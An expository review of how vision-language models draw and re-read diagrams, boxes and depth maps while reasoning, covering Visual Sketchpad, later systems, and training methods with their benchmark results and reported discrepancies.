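The maximum flow problem is to find how much can pass through a network from a source to a sink when each edge has a limited capacity. Hu and colleagues' example has three nodes, with a capacity of 4 from node 0 to node 2, 1 from node 0 to node 1, and 6 from node 1 to node 2. The direct edge carries 4 units and the route through node 1 carries 1, the capacity of its first edge, so the maximum flow from node 0 to node 2 is 5. A drawing with the capacities written on the edges makes the two routes easy to find, but the model still has to identify the bottlenecks and add up the flows. In larger networks the routes share edges, and the calculation becomes much harder than reading the picture.

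Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be matched so that the edges match too. Drawing them helps less than one might expect, because the same graph can take very different shapes. A ring of four nodes, for example, can look like a square or a bow tie. On this yes-or-no task, GPT-4o scored 50.8% without drawing, which is close to guessing, and only 65.3% with it, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 97.6%.

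With drawing, GPT-4 Turbo scored 30.5 points higher than GPT-4o on maximum flow and 32.3 points higher on isomorphism, even though Hu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the stronger model with images. If these gains came from reading pictures, one would expect GPT-4o to do better. NetworkX has functions that calculate a maximum flow or test for isomorphism, and GPT-4 Turbo may have used them more often.

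A later test makes this explanation more plausible. Lee, Chen and Liang (2025), in *Interactive Sketchpad*, built a mathematics tutor on GPT-4o and tried it on five of the same tasks. They let the model use code to calculate as well as draw, and wrote that Visual Sketchpad's prompts had encouraged it to rely on looking. GPT-4o scored 100% on maximum flow, 75.0% on isomorphism, 99.2% on connectivity, 96.5% on convexity and 95.6% on parity. Lee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of calculation, because they also changed the prompts and their system retried code that failed. But the largest gain over Visual Sketchpad, 33.7 points, was on maximum flow, where a program can return the answer directly.

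### Chess positions

The chess task gives a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for runs of empty squares. The model has to determine whether White won, Black won or the game was a draw. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the second row is "1b2b1Qp". To find the white queen ("Q"), a reader has to count one empty square, a bishop, two empty squares, another bishop and one more empty square, which puts the queen in the seventh column, on g7. A drawn board makes this counting unnecessary and makes it easy to see that the queen is next to the black king on g8 and protected by a white bishop on h6. This is checkmate, so White won.

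The board shows where the pieces are, but the model still has to work out that the king cannot escape and that no black piece can take the queen. This may be why GPT-4o gained only 3.5 points, or about nine questions. GPT-4 Turbo gained 13.8 points, but from a baseline of 50.4%. Claude 3 Opus's result suggests that understanding the position better helped more than having a picture of it.

### Auxiliary lines in geometry

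Hu and colleagues use the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees to introduce auxiliary lines. A triangle with corners A(0, 0), B(4, 0) and C(1, 3) can show what the line does. The angle at A has a tangent of 3/1, so it is about 71.6 degrees. The angle at B has a tangent of 3/3, so it is exactly 45 degrees. The angle at C has a cosine of 6/(√10 × √18), or about 0.447, so it is about 63.4 degrees.

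The auxiliary line runs through C parallel to AB. Since AB lies on the horizontal axis, this line is *y* = 3, and a model can draw part of it with one Matplotlib command, `plt.plot([-2, 5], [3, 3], '--')`. Three angles now meet at C on the lower side of the line.

| Angle at C, from left to right | Size | Equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Between the left half of the line and CA | 71.6° | the angle at A |
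| Between CA and CB | 63.4° | the triangle's own angle at C |
| Between CB and the right half of the line | 45° | the angle at B |

The first and last rows hold because a line crossing two parallel lines makes equal alternate angles. The three angles together form a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees.

The line provides a reason that applies to every triangle. It isn't needed to calculate the three angles, because a program can do that from the coordinates without drawing anything. A model that re-reads the figure only needs to recognise which angles correspond, rather than measure 71.6 degrees from the pixels, which it would probably do badly.

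In Hu and colleagues' geometry tests, the models had each diagram's Matplotlib code as well as the picture. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *GeoSketch* that Visual Sketchpad also depended on manual corrections to the description of each diagram. Their system extracts the points, lines and circles from the image, redraws the diagram from this description, and has a model compare the result with the original and correct any differences. It then draws with a small set of commands, such as joining two points or reflecting an object in a line. They also collected 390 problems that all require an auxiliary line or a movement of part of the figure. These problems test drawing more fairly than a general collection, in which many problems may need no extra line.

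Visual Sketchpad's geometry gain for GPT-4o was among that model's smallest in absolute terms, and the geometry test set may be very small. The paper does not give the set's size, but all four geometry scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests perhaps 24 or 48 problems. If there were 48, GPT-4o's gain of 4.2 points would mean it solved two more problems, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 8.3 points would mean it solved four more.

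More recent work on geometry suggests that the picture may not be the most useful part. In an experiment in *GeoTikzBridge* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B, an open vision-language model, proposed an auxiliary line for each problem that needed one. A second model wrote TikZ code for the diagram with the new line, and InternVL then tried to solve the problem with the code, the rendered image or both. The auxiliary lines helped in either form, but the code helped more than the image. This fits the triangle example, since the code specifies which points the line passes through.

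Drawing the figure correctly can also be harder than solving the problem. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) tested current models on olympiad geometry, with figures in Asymptote, a programming language for technical drawings. On average, only 36.14% of the programs compiled, and a vision-language model gave the figures an average score of 46.58%. Even when the models had received the solution, they drew figures that did not match it. Matplotlib may be easier for them, and *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) trains models to draw auxiliary lines in SVG, a text format for images. But builders can't assume that a model that solves difficult geometry problems well will also draw the figures reliably.

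### A newer model on competition mathematics

*Figure It Out* (Chen, Meng and Zhou, 2025) comes closest to testing a newer model on text questions. The study used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model from Alibaba, which could write code and receive the results in up to three rounds. The questions came from mathematics competitions and are much harder than the IsoBench tasks, so the study does not repeat the 2024 tests.

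One of their sample problems involves two squares of equal area, each with a corner at the centre of the other, and asks for the ratio of the total area they cover to the area of their overlap. If the squares have side 1 and sides parallel to the axes, one can put their centres at (0, 0) and (½, ½). The overlap is then a square of side ½, with area ¼. Together the squares cover 1 + 1 − ¼ = 1¾, so the ratio is 7.

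The model also answered 7, but its first description of the figure has the second square rotated by 45 degrees. A square in that position has no corner at the first square's centre, so the figure breaks a condition of the problem. By coincidence, it still overlaps the first square by exactly ¼, which is the correct ratio, so checking the final answer would not reveal the mistake.

Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American competition, and on BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100.

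| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, text only | 66.20% | 43% |
| Original model, prompted to draw | 63.33% | 46% |
| Original model, with a picture from an image generator (Qwen-Image) | 62.93% | 41% |
| Trained to draw, but without receiving the pictures | 76.67% | 47% |
| Trained to draw and receiving the pictures | 79.32% | 54% |

Prompting alone, the method both 2024 systems used, lowered one score by about 3 points and raised the other by 3. The gains on ASCII art and maximum flow were much larger. The original model was already good at working through these problems in text, and many competition problems have no obvious picture to draw. Pictures from an image generator lowered both scores, which supports the case for drawing precise figures with code.

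Training made a much larger difference, though some of the gain came from extra mathematics practice. A model that received similar training without drawing scored 46% on BeyondAIME. Its score on AIME 2025 is uncertain because one table in the paper gives 69.22% and another 73.33%. The version that never received its pictures still ran its code and read the text output. It kept about 10 of the 13 points gained on AIME 2025, but only 4 of the 11 gained on BeyondAIME. Receiving the pictures therefore added about 3 points on AIME 2025 and 7 on BeyondAIME. The 7-point figure is less certain because Chen and colleagues took only one answer per problem on BeyondAIME, compared with 64 on AIME 2025.

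## Marking photographs with boxes, masks and depth maps

Code can plot a function from its formula alone, but to mark objects in a photograph it needs their positions, which the question doesn't give. Visual Sketchpad gets most of these positions from specialist vision models, while newer systems often rely on the vision-language model's own estimates. Boxes drawn from those estimates add no outside information, though the model may detect a mistake when it is given the photograph with the boxes drawn on it.

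### The overlays and where they come from

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo five kinds of overlay for photographs, as well as a cropping tool.

| Overlay | Source | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered boxes | Grounding DINO, an object detector | Finding objects that the question names |
| Numbered, coloured masks | Segment Anything and Semantic-SAM, two segmentation models | Relations between objects |
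| Depth map | Depth Anything, a depth-estimation model | Deciding which of two things is closer |
| Boxed close-ups from a sliding-window search | Grounding DINO, applied to 16 parts of the image | Finding very small objects |
| Blend of two images | Ordinary image processing | Keeping labels visible on a depth map |

Grounding DINO accepts a short phrase, such as "red car", so it isn't limited to a fixed list of categories. It returns the photograph with boxes drawn on it and a list of their coordinates. Visual Sketchpad writes a box as [*x*, *y*, *w*, *h*], where *x* and *y* are the position of the upper-left corner, *w* is the width and *h* is the height, all as fractions of the image. The box [0.24, 0.21, 0.3, 0.4], from one of the docstrings, starts 24% of the way across and 21% of the way down, and ends at 54% and 61%. Other systems give the lower-right corner instead of the width and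 height. Code that expected that format would draw this box only 6% wide and 19% high, without raising an error.

The segmentation tool needs no phrase because it divides the whole image. This helps when a question refers to something by its relation to other things. In the docstring's example, the user wants a seat near the windows, and the model recommends the chair numbered 5. When the user asks for its position, the model looks up the fifth box in the list. The docstring also includes a warning against using segmentation to search for an object, which may be too small for a mask to help.

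Visual Sketchpad's depth maps use warmer colours for closer things, so a model that has to choose between two marked points can compare the colours there. However, the map may hide the marks. Hu and colleagues therefore provide a function that lays one image over another with adjustable transparency. In the usual formula, each pixel of the blend is

(1 − *α*) × background + *α* × overlay.

Their example lays the photograph over its depth map with *α* = 0.3. Suppose points A and B are equally far away, and one colour channel of the depth map has the value 200 at both. In the photograph, that channel is 255 at A and 55 at B, so in the blend it is 216.5 at A and 156.5 at B. The marks are visible again, but two equally distant points have different colours. It is safer to use the blend to find the points and the plain depth map to compare them.

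The sliding-window search found the balloons in the run described earlier. Its windows start at 0, 2/9, 4/9 and 6/9 along each side. Neighbouring windows overlap by 1/9 of the image's width or height, so any object smaller than that in both directions fits inside at least one window. An object can also appear in up to four windows, so a model that adds up the detections may count it four times.

According to its docstring, the search returns box positions relative to each window but not the position of the window itself. The balloons were easy to compare because both appeared in the same close-up. If they had been in separate windows, the model would have had to work out from the background which was higher. A builder can fix this by also returning where each window starts. For example, a box at 0.6 in a window that starts at 4/9 is at 4/9 + 0.6/3, or about 0.64, in the full image. The docstring's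 example also uses a different name for the search, `search_object_and_zoom`, which would probably cause an error if a model copied it.

### Visual Sketchpad's results in 2024

Hu and colleagues tested models on seven tasks with photographs. Five come from BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks that people find easy, and the other two are V\*Bench and MMVP.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with drawing | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with drawing |
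|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 257 | 66.0% | 80.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| MMVP | 300 | 85.3% | 86.3% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Relative depth | 124 | 71.8% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| Spatial relations | 143 | 72.0% | 81.1% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 150 | 64.0% | 70.7% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Matching the same point across photographs | 172 | 73.3% | 80.8% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 139 | 48.6% | 58.3% | 30.9% | 42.4% |

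GPT-4o gained 8.6 points on average and GPT-4 Turbo gained 7.7. Both models gained most on V\*Bench, where the tools could enlarge the object being asked about. GPT-4o's one-point gain on MMVP amounts to three questions out of 300. Both models also improved on the last three tasks, which involve several images, even though each tool works on one image at a time.

As with the mathematics results, the table is more reliable than the text. The abstract gives GPT-4o's spatial reasoning score as 83.9%, but that is its depth score, and the correct figure is 81.1%. Hu and colleagues also write that GPT-4o benefits more from drawing than GPT-4 Turbo does, but GPT-4 Turbo gained more on four of the seven tasks. They list 257 questions for V\*Bench, but all four scores in the table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 238, so the test set was probably smaller than stated.

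The paper claims a new record on every task. GPT-4o had already beaten the previous record on four of them without drawing, and its margin on jigsaw puzzles was one question. The V\*Bench record is more impressive because the previous best system, which scored 75.4%, used a search model trained specifically for that task.

Hu and colleagues also counted how often the models used each tool on the four tasks with the largest gains. On V\*Bench, both models mainly used detection, sliding-window search and cropping. They used depth maps for questions about relative depth, and boxes and masks for questions about spatial relations. GPT-4o used the tools more often overall.

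For relative depth, both models used the same depth tool, but GPT-4o gained 12.1 points and GPT-4 Turbo only 2.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was better at reading the depth map. This seems plausible, and it means that a builder can't judge a specialist tool by the quality of its output alone.

Hu and colleagues' explanation for the task of matching parts of similar objects is less convincing. They suggest that GPT-4o may have scored 15.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo because it used segmentation on 40% of the questions, while GPT-4 Turbo used detection on fewer than 20% and rarely used segmentation. But GPT-4o was already 17.7 points ahead without any tools. GPT-4 Turbo also gained 11.5 points despite seldom calling a specialist, so part of that gain may have come from the longer prompt and its worked examples.

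### Set-of-Mark and VisProg on the same questions

Hu and colleagues compared Visual Sketchpad with Set-of-Mark and VisProg on the four tasks that use a single image. These are GPT-4o's scores.

| Task | Direct answering | Visual Sketchpad | Set-of-Mark image only | Set-of-Mark image and original | VisProg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 66.0% | 80.3% | 49.0% | 68.1% | 32.4% |
| MMVP | 85.3% | 86.3% | 70.7% | 84.0% | 17.3% |
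| Relative depth | 71.8% | 83.9% | 62.9% | 75.0% | 46.8% |
| Spatial relations | 72.0% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 37.8% |

Set-of-Mark had the best score on spatial relations, but it led Visual Sketchpad by only three questions out of 143, and Visual Sketchpad was slightly ahead with GPT-4 Turbo. Still, a single image with numbered masks did about as well as a loop that used nearly 13,000 tokens per question. If an application mostly involves questions about how objects are arranged, it makes sense to try Set-of-Mark first.

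On the other tasks, replacing the photograph with its marked version lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points. Hu and colleagues think the marks confused the model. The masks may also have covered the small details that V\*Bench asks about. When GPT-4o also received the original photograph, it scored slightly above direct answering on V\*Bench and depth, and slightly below it on MMVP. Keeping the original next to any overlay is therefore an easy precaution.

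VisProg did much worse than direct answering, even though Hu and colleagues replaced its language model and question-answering module with GPT-4o. They suggest that each module makes some errors, which carry over to the next step. They also write that VisProg was worse than direct answering on every task, but their table shows one exception, relative depth with GPT-4 Turbo, where VisProg scored 67.8% and direct answering 66.1%.

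### A rerun with newer models

Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Image Generation*, tested Visual Sketchpad with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen-3.5-27B, a smaller open model. They used it as a baseline for their own system, REIMAGIN, which replaces the specialist vision models with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator. REIMAGIN's model still writes Python, but it can also request a picture by describing it. Only the depth questions come from the original Visual Sketchpad tests.

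| Task | Questions | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 26 | Which of five pieces fits a gap in a picture |
| Hidden objects | 100 | How many objects there are, including those behind a black square |
| Collision | 100 | What an object would hit if it moved forward or backward |
| Two views | 100 | How things are arranged in a room shown from two angles |
| Path tracing | 100 | Which letter a dashed line connects to each number |
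| Depth | 124 | Which of two marked points is closer to the camera |

For hidden objects, the score is an error, so lower is better. It equals 100 × |answer − true count| / (answer + true count). If there are 12 objects and the model answers 10, the error is 200/22, or about 9.1. The other scores are percentages of correct answers, and all results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Puzzle | Hidden objects (error) | Collision | Two views | Path tracing | Depth |
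|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No tools | 37.2 | 8.9 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 71.5 | 91.7 |
| | Visual Sketchpad | 38.5 | 9.7 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 74.7 | 99.2 |
| | REIMAGIN | 42.3 | 7.1 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | No tools | 29.5 | 12.5 | 44.7 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 83.9 |
| | Visual Sketchpad | 16.7 | 11.7 | 51.0 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 88.7 |
| | REIMAGIN | 44.9 | 7.4 | 54.0 | 43.7 | 73.5 | 89.2 |
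| Qwen-3.5-27B | No tools | 34.6 | 12.2 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 35.7 | 83.5 |
| | Visual Sketchpad | 25.6 | 8.7 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 91.1 |
| | REIMAGIN | 46.2 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 88.3 |

Visual Sketchpad helped most clearly on depth questions, where all three models gained 4.8 to 7.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 123 of the 124 questions correctly in every run, up from about 114 without tools. GPT-5 scored 83.9% without tools, the same as GPT-4o had scored with a depth map in 2024. Newer models therefore need the map less than GPT-4o did, but it still helps them.

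The depth model supplies almost exactly the information needed to answer the question, so much of the system's score may come from it. Neither paper's results table includes a score for Depth Anything alone, which a builder could measure by comparing its depth values at the two points. If this comparison did as well as the full system, the vision-language model would only be needed to understand the question.

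On puzzles and path tracing, Visual Sketchpad lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Qwen. Singhi and colleagues explain that these tasks require new visual content, which specialist models can't produce. An object detector can't show whether a piece fits a gap, and its boxes can't separate dashed lines, since a box around a long diagonal line also contains most of the others. REIMAGIN can use the image generator to make the dashed lines solid, so they are easier to follow. With this change, Qwen's path-tracing score rose from 35.7% without tools to 78.5%.

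GPT-5's accuracy on puzzles fell from 29.5% to 16.7%, the largest drop in the table. Random guessing among the five pieces would average 20%. But there are only 26 puzzles, and GPT-5 went from 23 correct answers to 13 over three runs of the same questions. The result is a good reason to test for harm, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how much to expect.

The explanation fits the remaining tasks less well. A detector can count the visible objects but not the ones behind the black square, so it supplies only part of the answer. Visual Sketchpad reduced the error for Qwen and GPT-5 but increased it slightly for Gemini, which was the best at counting without tools. In the collision task, boxes show where the objects are but not which way they face. Gemini and GPT-5 still gained about 5 and 6 points, while Qwen lost almost 4.

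A builder could therefore start by asking what information the model lacks and whether a specialist vision model measures it. The builder should then offer the tools only for the types of question where they help in a test, because tools that improve answers about depth could make answers to puzzles worse.

REIMAGIN did better than Visual Sketchpad in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Visual Sketchpad did better on depth with both Gemini and Qwen, though Singhi and colleagues mention only the Gemini result as an exception. They designed REIMAGIN and wrote its task instructions, which could favour it. However, REIMAGIN lost accuracy on all six tasks when they disabled its image generator, so the instructions can't account for its whole advantage.

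The depth results also show that maps from a weak source can be worse than no maps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.7% without tools and 99.2% in Visual Sketchpad, which used maps from Depth Anything. In REIMAGIN, it scored 94.6% with maps from Nano Banana Pro, 94.0% with maps from an open Qwen image editor, and 89.1% with maps from FLUX.2, another open image generator. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Visual Sketchpad and REIMAGIN use different prompts.

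Even a good image generator was of little use without instructions. When Singhi and colleagues gave Gemini access to Nano Banana Pro but no advice on what to draw for each task, its depth score was 90.3% and its error on hidden objects rose to 12.1. Both results were worse than with no tools. They then had Gemini write and revise its own instructions using up to 100 practice questions per task, at a one-time cost of about $214. The resulting instructions included requesting a depth map for depth questions and an arrow for collisions. With them, Gemini's depth score rose to 94.3%, nearly the same as with the handwritten instructions.

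Singhi and colleagues also measured the running cost with Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the cost of direct answering, which the 2024 paper had left out.

| Method | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2,300 | $0.01 | 38 seconds |
| Visual Sketchpad | 21,500 | $0.04 | 52 seconds |
| REIMAGIN | 21,300 | $0.16 | 76 seconds |

Visual Sketchpad used about nine times as many tokens as direct answering and cost about four times as much, not counting the cost of running the specialists. It made an average of 1.83 requests to Gemini per question. Drawing a picture and re-reading it takes at least two requests, so the model must have answered at least 17% of the questions without doing so.

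### When the model places its own marks

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's image as part of their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025), the models did this without separate specialist models. These operations change the view of the photograph, but to add boxes or arrows without a specialist, a model also has to estimate their coordinates.

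Google presented this kind of drawing in January 2026 as part of Agentic Vision, a feature of Gemini 3 Flash. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop much like Visual Sketchpad's. In its example, the user asks how many digits are on a hand. The model draws a box and a number on each finger it identifies, then answers using the marked image, which Doshi calls a "visual scratchpad".

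The numbers can stop the model from skipping or repeating a finger as it counts. However, Doshi's claim that the answer rests on "pixel-perfect understanding" goes too far, because the model itself locates the fingers. If the model boxes only five fingers on a six-fingered hand, the numbers will support the wrong answer unless it detects the unmarked finger when it processes the image again. A separate detector could also miss the finger, but its mistakes would be partly independent of the model's.

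Doshi reports that code execution improves scores on most vision benchmarks by 5–10%, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The figure covers everything the model does with code, including cropping, drawing and arithmetic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes. Cropping may account for much of the improvement, since Google trained the model to enlarge small details without being asked. One company that checks building plans reported a 5% gain in accuracy, which Doshi attributes to repeated close inspection of parts of the plans.

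The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*, reported the 5–10% figure as Google's own claim and noted that o3 had offered similar abilities earlier. It also said that many of the new features needed explicit instructions. Doshi gives rotation and visual arithmetic as examples. A builder who wants boxes on every countable object should therefore request them in the prompt and check the trace for them.

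Google's *Code execution*, a guide to the Gemini programming interface, lists image annotation as one use of general code execution and gives the example of drawing arrows to show relationships. As of October 2026, its sample code uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the guide instructs developers to turn on both code execution and the model's thinking mode. The code can run for up to 30 seconds, and the model can rewrite it up to five times after an error.

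Google's environment includes Matplotlib for plots, Pillow and OpenCV for image processing, and a chess library. It doesn't include NetworkX, which Visual Sketchpad used to draw graphs, or any of Visual Sketchpad's specialist vision models. Users can't install their own libraries, but Google lets Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models combine code execution with functions that the developer provides. A developer could offer a detector that way and run it on a separate server.

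OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* also relies on the model's own coordinates. It recommends asking for boxes as [x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max] on a grid from 0 to 999, partly because they are easy to draw and crop. On a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, one step of this grid is about 4 pixels. That is precise enough for most boxes, so the main risk is that the model estimates the coordinates badly, as GPT-5 did in Collins and colleagues' dot-joining test. OpenAI suggests adding its code tool when a person would need to enlarge, crop or rotate the image.

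Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide to its Gemini Robotics ER models, has the most direct examples of marking a photograph. One prompt asks for the coordinates of all the compostable objects on a table and a copy of the image with the boxes drawn on it. The sample answer lists five boxes. Another prompt asks for coloured arrows from each piece of rubbish to the right bin. Google gives no accuracy figures for either task.

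Both prompts tell the model to return the finished image to the user. The model may draw it after deciding on an answer, in which case the image only illustrates the result. To use the boxes as a scratchpad, a builder should ask the model to draw them first, give it the marked image, and only then ask for the count or the choice of bin.

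## Choosing a drawing language and training a model to use it

Most of the systems described so far prompt a general-purpose model to draw in Python. A builder can instead have the model write SVG, a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates, and can train the model on examples of drawing.

### One auxiliary line in two languages

A solution for the earlier triangle, with corners A(0, 0), B(4, 0) and C(1, 3), might need a line from A perpendicular to BC. A Python program can calculate where that line meets BC.

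```python
A, B, C = np.array([0, 0]), np.array([4, 0]), np.array([1, 3])
t = (A - B) @ (C - B) / ((C - B) @ (C - B))
F = B + t * (C - B)
plt.plot([A[0], F[0]], [A[1], F[1]], '--')
```

The second line of code calculates how far along BC the right angle lies. Here *t* is 12/18, or two-thirds, which puts F at (2, 2). The model doesn't need these values to write the code, and the last three lines would work for any triangle.

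SVG measures positions from the top-left corner of the canvas, with *y* increasing downward. On a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 units, the triangle could have A at (100, 800), B at (900, 800) and C at (300, 200). The same auxiliary line is then a single SVG element.

```xml
<line x1="100" y1="800" x2="500" y2="400" stroke="red" stroke-dasharray="12 8"/>
```

The SVG text contains the coordinates of both ends of the line, but SVG doesn't calculate them, so the model has to find the point (500, 400) itself. If it wrote (540, 400) instead, the line would run about 28 units past BC and cross it about 3 degrees away from a right angle, and the renderer would not report an error.

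*Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* argues for SVG, which its SVGLM models learn to write. SVGLM's developers object that Python often hides coordinates in variables and loops, so a reader can't tell from the code where things are. A sample program in *V-Thinker* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It draws a radius with `ax.plot([cx, Ax], [cy, Ay], …)`, and the reader has to look elsewhere for the four numbers. SVGLM's developers also note that Python drawings depend on particular software, so a library update can break code that used to work.

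SVG is easy to edit because each shape is a separate element. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) presents precise editing of complex SVG as one of its system's main capabilities. An SVG renderer also needs less protection than a Python interpreter, although builders should disable the scripts SVG allows.

Python is the better choice when a position follows from a formula or a geometric condition. SVG works nearly as well when the model marks an existing image, because the model has to estimate the positions in either language. A builder can also have Python calculate the positions and write them into an SVG file.

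### Making the training examples

Prompted models may make little use of diagrams. *MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 512 mathematical tasks that call for a figure and found that the models still reasoned mainly in symbols.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions that contain drawing code. The rendered image follows the code, as it would in real use, but the model is trained to predict only the text and code because it doesn't produce the image. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new problems and training makes the attempts that score well more likely.

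Published solutions rarely include drawing code, so developers have to create it. In *CodePlot-CoT*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from 900,000 secondary-school problems whose solutions contained pictures. They filtered these to 178,150 problems, about four-fifths of them geometry, and called the dataset Math-VR. To turn the pictures into Python, they trained a converter on some of the image-code pairs from *MathCoder-VL* (2025). The converter wrote several programs for each picture, and GPT-4.1 chose the best one.

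In a test on 1,000 pictures, all of the converter's programs ran. GPT-4.1 judged the converter's copy the closest to the original in 554 cases, compared with 207 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 190 for MathCoder-VL's converter and 49 for OpenAI's o3. However, the closest of four copies may still be wrong. All of MathCoder-VL's programs ran in Duan and colleagues' test, but when Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) checked conversions by eye in *DeepSketcher*, MathCoder-VL's converter, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each succeeded less than 10% of the time.

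Zhang and colleagues therefore began with images that already had source code. One model solves the problem and describes the changes needed to the image in words, such as "draw a tangent line". A second model rewrites the code, and the renderer returns the new image. With this help, GPT-4.1 solved 80% of a sample of problems within eight attempts, compared with 72% alone. The first round produced 6,000 worked solutions.

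The researchers worried that machine-written questions differ too much from those that teachers write, so they also converted existing problems and expanded the set to 31,000. They kept a converted picture if at least one of several models could still answer the question with it. This check is weak because a model can sometimes answer from the question's text alone or by guessing.

Qiao and colleagues had GPT-5 invent the problems for their model, V-Thinker. Starting from a list of concepts, GPT-5 wrote each question, the code for its figure and any added lines, and the reasoning. Another model checked the answer and the pictures. If the pictures were sound but the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 rewrote the question to fit the pictures. This produced 400,000 examples with no conversion errors, but the collection has the drawback that worried Zhang and colleagues.

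### Gains from fine-tuning

CodePlot-CoT is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B that Duan and colleagues fine-tuned on Math-VR to draw as it works and re-read its drawings. They tested it on 2,500 English questions from Math-VR and used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. GPT-4.1's grades matched those of student graders fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one on solutions with drawings and one on the same solutions with the drawings removed.

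| Model | Text-only questions | Questions with an image | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 10.6% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| CodePlot-CoT (32B) | 31.6% | 15.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 3B, text-only fine-tuning | 12.7% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 3B, fine-tuned to draw | 13.6% | 7.4% | 9.9% |

The gain over all questions was 12.1 percentage points. The "up to 21%" in the paper's abstract applies only to the text-only questions.

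Text-only training improved the 3B model by 3.1 points and drawing added another 1.5, even though Duan and colleagues describe the first improvement as marginal and the second as substantial. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the text-only model, since some of its solutions probably refer to missing pictures. There was no text-only version of the 32B model, so it is unknown how much of its larger gain came from drawing.

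CodePlot-CoT drew an average of 1.37 pictures per problem, using about 821 tokens of code for each. Its complete solutions averaged 1,692 tokens, less than half the original model's 3,847. Learning to draw therefore doesn't have to make answers longer, though the short published solutions in the training data may explain the difference.

Duan and colleagues also conclude that visual reasoning with code matters more than model size or longer reasoning in text. That is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 64.7% on the same questions without this training. Code may also not be essential for precise drawing. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0% on Math-VR for GeoWeave-8B, which generates its pictures directly. CodePlot-CoT scored 47.0%, even with partial credit for unfinished solutions. However, GeoWeave has a newer base model, so its higher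 score may not be due to how it draws.

DeepSketcher uses code only to make its training data. A vision-language model converts an image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its contents. When DeepSketcher outputs an instruction to change the image, such as shading part of a circle, a built-in editor alters the embeddings directly. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to reason with correctly edited pictures. They then trained the editor to produce those pictures' embeddings, and finally trained the model and editor together.

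The finished model needs no interpreter but produces no rendered image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well people can interpret its reasoning.

DeepSketcher averaged 46.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A version trained on the same problems with text-only reasoning averaged 44.4%, so the visual edits added 1.6 points. The paper's comparison gives DeepSketcher's average as 45.1%, but that figure includes a sixth benchmark for which there is no text-only score, so it can't be compared with the 44.4%.

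For both DeepSketcher and the 3B version of CodePlot-CoT, more than half of the improvement came from training on text. Dong and colleagues also cite *GeoMathCode*, a study in which removing code generation left answers about as accurate.

### Adding reinforcement learning

V-Thinker has the same base model as DeepSketcher but writes Python and receives the rendered images. Qiao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 40,000 questions about the positions of points, then on the 400,000 drawing examples. They then used reinforcement learning on another 40,000 problems. They chose 3,000 of these because the base model failed with the original figure but succeeded with the edited one, which is a sensible way to find problems where a drawing helps.

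The reward for each attempt was

*R* = *R*_accuracy + 0.5 *R*_format + 0.3 *R*_tool,

where the last term counts only if the answer is correct. If each component is worth 1, a correct, properly formatted answer earns 1.8 with a tool and 1.5 without one. The model can also earn the bonus with a drawing that it doesn't use.

Qiao and colleagues tested V-Thinker on their own benchmark, VTBench, which has 500 questions of each of three types. For a problem to be included, at least three of five experts had to agree that it required interaction with the image.

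| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a point | 12.6% | 18.6% |
| Following a drawing instruction | 8.8% | 31.6% |
| Solving a problem | 31.8% | 40.4% |

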